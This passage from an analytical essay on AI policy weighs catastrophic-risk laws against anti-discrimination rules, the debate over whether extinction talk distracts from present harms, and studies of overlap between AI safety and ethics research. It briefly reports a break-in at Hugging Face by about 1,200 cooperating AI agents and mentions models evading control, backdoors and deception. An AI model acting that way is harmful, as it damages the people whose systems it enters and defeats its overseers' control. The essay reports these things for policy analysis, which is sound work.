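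Discrimination also became less prominent over successive drafts of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. The second, a month later, narrowed that entry to large-scale illegal discrimination. The third, of March 2025, listed it only among additional risks that developers might consider.

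Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the third draft made the protection of fundamental rights largely optional. Their legal argument was good because the Act mentions fundamental rights when it defines systemic risk. But the same definition limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models. A defender of the draft could reply that a small scoring model can discriminate as much as a large one, and that the Act's high-risk rules already cover such discrimination. This reply became weaker when the Union postponed those rules.

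The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Developers who sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists non-discrimination as one area to consider. A developer can't ignore that area, but need not examine it further after concluding that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

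In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp offer a reason why such lists favour catastrophic risks. Extinction, they argue, seems a neutral concern because almost everyone opposes it, so concentrating on it lets people avoid disputes about justice and democracy. Both work for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that says it takes long-term risks seriously but puts rights first. Their explanation fits the Code fairly well, since almost everyone opposes chemical weapons, but harmful manipulation stayed on the list even though people disagree a great deal about what counts as such.

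### American states

American states have mostly written separate laws for the two kinds of harm.

| Law | Subject | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Much the same companies, since amendments in 2026 | From January 2027 |
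| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Large developers of the most advanced models | From January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Developers and users of the software, with no computing threshold | From January 2027, but a lawsuit may delay enforcement |
| California employment regulations | Discrimination at work | Employers with at least five employees | In force since October 2025 |

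California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident, involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A million unfair rejections would not count, however much they cost. Most of the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either, because they don't involve a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

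Illinois went further in July 2026. Under its new law, AI developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Illinois will also be the first state to require independent audits of AI companies.

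Colorado's 2024 law, the first comprehensive state law on AI, took the opposite approach. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, assess the effects every year and report problems to the state's attorney general. It never took effect, and in May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement that dropped the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

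The new law relies mostly on individual redress. It covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. As Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains, an organisation must tell people before software materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to describe it and the software's part in it. They can then correct wrong information about themselves and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the case.

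These rights would help someone the software had confused with another person of the same name. They would do less for the applicant in the opening example, whose CV mentioned a women's football team. She has nothing to correct, because her CV is accurate and the law does not let people correct predictions or scores. She can ask for a human review, and the reviewer must have authority to overrule the software. But a reviewer looking at one application won't see that the software marks down women in general.

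The law would also miss two of the best-known cases of bias. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists fraud prevention among the exclusions and reports that the law does not apply to state and local governments. Either exception would probably have excluded a case like the Dutch tax administration's false accusations. Organisations subject to the federal health privacy law are also generally exempt, which would exclude most hospitals that use a risk score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

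Even this law may not be enforceable on time. Musk's xAI has sued over it, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted the law's detailed rules in late November. xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law. If xAI does ask, the attorney general can't enforce the law until two weeks after the court rules.

Older laws still forbid discrimination by employers and landlords, whatever tools they use. Colorado's law doesn't let people sue for a missing notice, but it sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and user when someone sues for discrimination. California's employment regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring, let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, and make employers keep the relevant data for four years. That data could give auditors the figures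 they need.

### Do companies support only the laws that cost them little?

In October 2026, an article in MIT Technology Review criticised industry-backed AI laws for targeting the worst outcomes while neglecting everyday harm. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law on catastrophes, while xAI challenged Colorado's law on everyday decisions in court. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

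Between 2025 and 2026, laws on catastrophic risk generally became stricter and laws on discrimination became weaker. Illinois added audits to what California had required, whereas Colorado dropped its duty of care and the European Union delayed its high-risk rules. Lobbying by AI companies may explain part of this difference. But a law on catastrophic risk affects a handful of very rich companies, while a law on automated decisions affects every bank, landlord and employer that buys the software. Legislators would therefore hear many more complaints about laws on automated decisions even if AI companies never lobbied.

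Supporters of catastrophe laws have faced this criticism before, and not always from people who wanted stronger protection against everyday harms. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Several members of Congress opposed it in a letter, partly because it concentrated on extreme risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and lost jobs. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls this "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Newsom vetoed the bill, which blocked its safety tests without adding any protection against bias.

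Critics of California's SB 1047 said it neglected the everyday risks of AI. A supporter of the bill writing in The Nation (2024) compared this objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. California lawmakers introduced over 50 AI bills that year, many of them on those everyday risks. The supporter added that SB 1047 was aimed at practical harms, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, and not directly at human extinction.

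The comparison is fair, provided that legislators also address present harms. Illinois did so with a ban on discriminatory use of AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026, months before the governor signed the state's law on catastrophic risks. When the governor signed that law, the Speaker of the Illinois House said that AI was still raising online prices and electricity bills and affecting people's access to accurate information, and legislators may take up more rules. The critics have a stronger case in Colorado, which scaled back its measure on present harms, but nobody has shown that other states' catastrophe laws caused the retreat.

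Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that laws for a few leading developers may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete". Both sides could accept this position. AI companies depend on data brokers, search engines and cloud computing, which the United States never properly regulated. A safety test for the newest model does nothing about the sale of the personal data that other systems use to judge people.

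### Institutions that dropped bias

Public institutions have also separated the two problems. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government expected it to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit serious crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

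The American government made a similar change. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the government had dropped AI fairness from its instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners and was asking them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The president's order against "woke AI" also makes this a priority. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still studies some political slant, and in September it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government about four times as often as American models did.

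The International AI Safety Report left bias to other bodies in 2026, but it still covers other present harms, such as fraud, fake sexual images and effects on employment, as well as catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. So the reason for leaving out bias was not that it is a present harm.

Specialisation can be sensible, since the staff of Britain's equality and data protection regulators know far more about discrimination law than an expert on computer viruses does. But the AI Security Institute has technical staff and early access to leading companies' models, which an equality regulator generally lacks. If the institute finds during a security test that a model writes worse references for Black applicants, it could easily tell the equality regulator. A government that tells its best-equipped testers to ignore bias will miss some of the problems they could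 find.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar proposes building companies' duties around the interests that the law protects, listing privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. Biased hiring and the Hugging Face break-in would then come under one legal structure, the first mainly as a threat to equality and the second as a threat to safety. This would help to reveal gaps, such as Colorado's exception for governments. Regulators would still need different instruments for each threat, such as hiring records for equality and tests of agents for safety.

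Some protections could cover both problems with small changes. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. A legislature could extend that protection to an engineer who reports that her company is hiding evidence of bias, mostly by widening a definition.

Preparing for disasters also protects people, and it doesn't require agreement about superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the argument for existential risk from AI but agrees with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Before Covid, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for a pandemic for $1 to $2 per person a year. Better hospitals and computer defences would limit the damage from a disaster whether an AI system, a terrorist or a bat virus caused it, but they wouldn't help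 a job applicant rejected by a biased AI system.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and encourage competition. The present American arrangement is a poor substitute. They report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. An agency with published rules would be easier to predict and to challenge in court. It could also hire employment statisticians and computer-security experts, and give both groups the same right to inspect companies' records.

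But a single agency for both can lose half its mission in one political decision. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's priorities by announcement. It could not have done the same to the equality regulator, because Parliament had set that regulator's duties by law.

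## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics would partly blame talk of extinction for governments' retreat from work on bias. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's statement proposed, because attention, money and lawmaking are all limited. They don't want research on that risk to stop. They point out that an asteroid could also wipe us out, but governments spend little on deflecting one because an impact is unlikely and climate change is more pressing.

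Attention to extinction could change what the public worries about, where money and researchers go, or how legislators spend their time. These are three separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

Calling extinction risk a distraction from present harms also presupposes that it matters less than they do. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten would think a large shift of attention overdue. A survey of attention can't settle which of them is right.

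Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument's first premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects would distract people from present harms.

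For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow that some distraction may occur. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a side in this dispute.

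### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

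One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though only the June experiment included all three ratings.

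The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
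| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February, P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May, P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May, P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. These values include a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, even if the headlines had no effect.

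The only result that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. It narrowly misses the cut-off, which is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason is that the effect failed to reappear in June, in a larger sample. The June estimate is itself uncertain, since its uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15. That makes the data compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A plain average of the May and June results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. (Half the people in May were British and nobody in June was, so nationality might explain some of the difference.)

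Reading about extinction therefore probably doesn't make people care noticeably less about bias or lost jobs, at least for the length of a survey. Hoes and Gilardi can't say what a year of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, while an editor with one front page has to choose. And the researchers decided what everyone read, whereas part of the complaint is about which stories editors decide to print. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, regulation and institutional agendas are affected.

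Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objects on moral grounds. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argues that low-wage workers, disabled people and others are already at risk, and that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. People who fear extinction needn't believe this, and most would deny it. But her objection is about whose danger counts as an emergency, and a survey can't resolve that, even if respondents rate present harms highly.

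### Searches and headlines

Swoboda and colleagues cite Google searches, which people make without a researcher's prompting, as evidence that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. Interest in extinction jumped in the spring of 2023, with the letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Afterwards, searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation (a measure of their usual fluctuation) above their level between ChatGPT's launch and that spring. Searches for "AI ethics" were a full standard deviation higher, while those for autonomous weapons were half a standard deviation lower. Several well-known critics of AI also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

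General excitement about AI could have raised all of these figures and hidden a distraction effect. A rough statistical model of searches since January 2022, designed to control for that excitement, gives small and mixed effects. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for algorithmic bias rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, which could be chance, and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. The model assumes that no other hidden cause affects both subjects, which is doubtful. Searches for Emily Bender rose by about 0.4, perhaps because journalists writing about extinction wanted someone who disagreed. If so, the rise would show interest in the dispute, not necessarily in biased software.

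On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views.

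Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, contrast this with that summer's break-ins by AI agents, which had produced only "a smattering of headlines". They put the difference at orders of magnitude but give no count. They say the difference arises because hacks are in the news every day and these, as far as anyone knew, hurt no ordinary people, whereas the prospect of everyone dying is visceral.

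Coxon's warning did not distract most of the press from the Hugging Face break-in, because the detailed reports came out in August and most outlets had passed over the story before he said anything. He then gave it new publicity, and some people probably heard of the break-in only because he had warned on television that they might die. He called such attacks "warning shots", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* later used the break-ins and his warning together to argue for aggressive regulation.

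That fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that learning one reason to fear AI seldom makes the other reasons less frightening. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or computers as the country's most important problem, although many say they are worried when asked. An alarming story about AI can therefore draw attention from other subjects, such as inflation or immigration, rather than from AI's present harms.

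The two sides may also be measuring different things, one the share of coverage that goes to present harms and the other the amount. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI in a month, 90 on present harms and ten on extinction. After a famous resignation, they run 300 in a month, 100 on present harms and 200 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to a third, so a campaigner against biased software may well feel crowded out, even though the number of stories on present harms has risen from 90 to 100.

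The September case is limited evidence, though. Unlike a hiring tool that marks down women, the break-ins fit naturally into a story about extinction because they were small examples of loss of control. A proper test would count stories about discrimination before and after 8 September.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse, though he also defends Coxon against false stories about his career. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* blames both the warnings and the conspiracy theories about them for displacing careful analysis of risk. That complaint may be better supported, since much of the September debate was about whether Coxon was sincere.

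### Money and researchers

Research on extinction and research on present harms are more likely to compete for money and researchers' time than for attention. A dollar or an hour spent on extinction can't be spent on anything else, so that work must displace something, though it may not displace research on fairness. Its donors might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or kept the money.

The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major American funders of groups that work on present harms. Some of their grants from before and after extinction risk became a public issue can be compared directly.

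| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years | $0.35 million over two years |

Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. In 2021, MacArthur gave the Distributed AI Research Institute a two-year grant of $1 million, but the known grants for 2023 don't include a renewal. Still, on 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

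These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much more. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a shift in attention in the spring of 2023 might not have affected their budgets by the end of that year. ChatGPT had also increased interest in every AI question, so groups working on bias might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures also don't cover the three years since.

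Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes Marcus's guess that "doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. He gives no source for the sum in that passage. Even if he is right, we can't tell from the total who, if anyone, received less money as a result.

The evidence on talent is even thinner, and some safety advocates make the opposite accusation. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fears that people who see bias as "the real problem" will draw money and researchers away from alignment. Another recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, has complained that small modern issues derail his cause. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether fear of extinction weakens concern about present harms, so the opposite effect also remains an open question. In principle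 there must be a trade-off in money and talent, but the figures don't show that attention to extinction has drawn either away from work on present harms.

### Legislators' time

Richards and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws each year, and that a law designed for superintelligence may serve other purposes badly. For example, if a government restricted the open release of models to prevent a rogue AI, it could make models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies keep a monopoly. The second objection is arguably more serious, because a parliament with unlimited time could still pass such a law.

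Early on, attention to extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on faked content and vetoed the main bill on catastrophes. Narayanan has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy. He cites the executive order as an early example of safety and ethics campaigners benefiting from each other's efforts, even though they generally wouldn't work together. His criticism of the coverage in September 2026 is about the news media, so it doesn't necessarily mean he has returned to his earlier view.

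Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were already dealing with bias. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit doesn't spend its time on habitat loss either. But the reply depends on those other bodies dealing with bias, and Britain later told its own AI institute not to work on it.

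*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a British House of Lords view that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Attention to extinction might help explain why laws on discrimination have weakened since 2025 while laws on catastrophic risks have become stricter, but so might lobbying and the Trump administration's own politics. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims instead that AI ethics hurt AI safety, because the association between them made officials hostile to the word "safety".

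The claim that extinction draws attention away from present harms is plausible for particular meetings, such as the British summit, but so far unproven as an explanation of why some laws passed and others didn't. To show that extinction had used up legislators' time, critics would need something like a discrimination bill that died because its committee had spent the session on rogue AI. The alarm of September 2026 seems to have made legislators more active. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which is scornful of that alarm, concedes that it got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with new action in states and cities and a bipartisan federal bill, although that bill had stalled.

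### A way to avoid blame?

Many critics go further and accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to escape responsibility. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers on AI's social harms, calls it "a ploy for regulatory capture" by companies that should be liable under existing law. In a *WIRED* interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, she mocks the idea that models "went rogue", comparing it to asking why a collapsed bridge decided to fall instead of who built it so badly.

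The Contrarian calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass blame along until no one is held responsible, because talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are doing. Bender also sees a commercial motive. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are about to arrive and customers should buy them soon.

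These accusations are not entirely consistent. A company that wanted regulators to shut out its smaller rivals would welcome strict rules, but one that only wanted to impress customers would have little reason to invite a ban. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres just as the companies need to grow and prepare to go public. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which would make little sense if such warnings helped the company sell its products.

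Many of the people who warn of extinction have no obvious stake in an AI company. Academics and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside executives, and Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Big Technology notes that a whistleblower can still gain a book deal or a new career, but that doesn't make the warning false.

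Showing that people are sincere answers only half of the charge, because a company can still exploit a sincere fear. If its AI agents break into someone's servers, the company looks better saying that its model went rogue than admitting that it failed to secure the model, though both may be true. The law has long handled similar cases. A dog's owner usually can't escape responsibility for a bite by explaining why the dog did it. Believing that AI might one day kill everyone is no reason to excuse the company that built it, and someone who believes this might reasonably want the company to face heavier penalties.

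Narayanan and Kapoor add that the warnings may be sincere but mistaken and bad for safety, a possibility both sides tend to forget. If so, the warnings could waste attention without anyone having planned it.

### AI that does as it is told

A sharper version of the distraction argument appeared in October 2026, in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. It contends that speculation about uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its masters. The main example is Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to generate lists of people to kill. He also described an automated system, called "Where's Daddy?", that signalled when they had entered their family homes, where the army then bombed them. (The army has denied using AI to identify militants.)

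If Abraham's account is right, the software did what the army wanted, so better alignment would not have protected the families, just as it would not protect the prejudiced landlord's applicants. The main complaint is also not that a biased model treated people unfairly, so these deaths don't fit easily into a debate limited to bias and extinction. Focusing on whether the machine will obey can draw attention away from who is giving the orders.

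Even here, fear of extinction may not be what causes the neglect, since people can ignore a distant war for other reasons. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* doesn't dismiss that fear. It describes AI as the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and recommends nationalising the companies and building an international system to limit its spread. Many people worried about extinction could support these measures. Only its demand to punish those who use AI to commit war crimes deals directly with machines that work as intended.

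## Should researchers on the two kinds of harm share one field and one name?

People who want to merge AI ethics and AI safety usually assume that researchers in the two fields hardly work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers with whom.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing a phrase from either a list of safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or a list of ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed papers with phrases from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with phrases from both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were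 mixed.

They sorted authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together. Their main measure was *homophily*, the share of links that join two authors from the same field, which was 83.1%. Their figures imply that of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety authors, 362 joined two ethics authors, and 169 joined a safety author to an ethics author. If these authors had picked their co-authors at random, only about half of the links would have been within one field.

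That is a clear separation, but the numbers add up only if the count leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side. There were 2,328 mixed authors among the 4,564 people in the network, slightly more than half. The 83.1% therefore shows little about the people most likely to connect the fields. (Many of them may not connect much, since a safety researcher who once mentioned misinformation in an abstract could count as mixed.)

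Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. People with many co-authors connect almost any research network, so the 88.1% figure is weak evidence of anything particular to these two fields.

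Another test gives better evidence of a gap. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The share was slightly lower still, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers, so AI ethics may be less of a single field than people would assume from its name.

It's also unclear how much separation is normal, because Roytburg and Miller didn't measure another pair of neighbouring fields for comparison. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with other heart surgeons, and that isn't a sign of conflict with dermatologists.

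### Four ways to treat the other field

Researchers can also take each other's ideas seriously without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this in 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The rest were safety papers taken from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

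A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations of high and low scores, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

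| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers cover both sets of concerns without asking how they interact. A conference might hold one session on fairness and another on alignment, each attended by different people. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field. In critical bridging, they state where the fields disagree and still look for work they can do together.

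Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This could happen even if ethics researchers were no more quarrelsome, because anyone who accepts the distraction argument has a reason to attack research on extinction, whereas a safety researcher who thinks bias is a minor problem can ignore it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in confrontation, because it can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative.

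"Disengagement" is a harsher word than the method justifies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss them. A paper on making image recognition work in fog would count as disengaged, even though those tensions have no obvious bearing on its topic. Most of the 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged are probably ordinary specialised work.

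The sorting is also less reliable than the exact counts suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by scoring them themselves and comparing their scores with the model's. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than luck would produce. If two judges agreed on 74% of papers and chance alone would give 50%, for example, kappa would be 0.48. That was the actual kappa for engagement at first, and for integration it was 0.38. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The model may well have noticed things they had missed, but the higher figures no longer measure independent agreement.

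Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. Even if they had found no mistakes among those 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would be roughly 100 papers across the whole group, more than the 59 in the bridging group. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for bridging papers. So bridging is certainly rare in these papers, but it could easily be two or three times as common as the table suggests.

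### Problems that both fields study

Low contact between fields matters more if they are working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most striking overlap in methods for learning what people value, which both fields need to build systems that act on those values. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers typically take a technique from safety research, such as training a model on human preferences, and examine whose preferences it should learn. Confrontational papers attack the same technique, arguing that nobody can combine conflicting values into one target.

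Researchers in both fields also study interpretability, or how a system reaches its outputs, though often for different purposes. A woman whose loan application is rejected needs an explanation she can use, such as that she would have qualified with $3,000 less debt. An engineer checking an AI system for deception needs to know which internal calculations produced an answer, which an explanation like hers doesn't reveal. Still, a tool that revealed those calculations might also show that the lender's software was inferring the woman's ethnicity from her address.

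Auditing is a third common interest, and researchers in both fields doubt that the usual tests measure what they are supposed to. But among researchers who bridge the fields, those from safety seem to give auditing more attention. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with one of the 21 from ethics.

Other subjects appear almost entirely in one side's papers. Only the ethics papers discussed letting affected people take part in a system's design or appeal its decisions. "Backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, came up only in the safety papers, as did nearly all discussion of outsiders tampering with an agent's reward. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models withstand deliberate attacks, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

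Papers that cross the divide mentioned discrimination and related harms more often than disengaged papers did, but were less likely to offer a way to measure or reduce unfairness. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. If they are real, a researcher can appear to bridge the fields by naming bias as a danger while leaving the work on it to others.

The best reason for researchers in the two fields to talk is that a safeguard developed in one field can cause the harm studied in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 finding by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that never spoke to anyone who studies bias might use such a method and count it as a success.

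Both fields may also be neglecting how AI systems that are safe individually could fail as a group, which only six of the papers spanning the two fields considered. About 1,200 agents cooperated in the break-in at Hugging Face. Similarly, if every large employer bought the same hiring software, a single bias in it could shut an applicant out of a whole profession.

### The case for a broad definition

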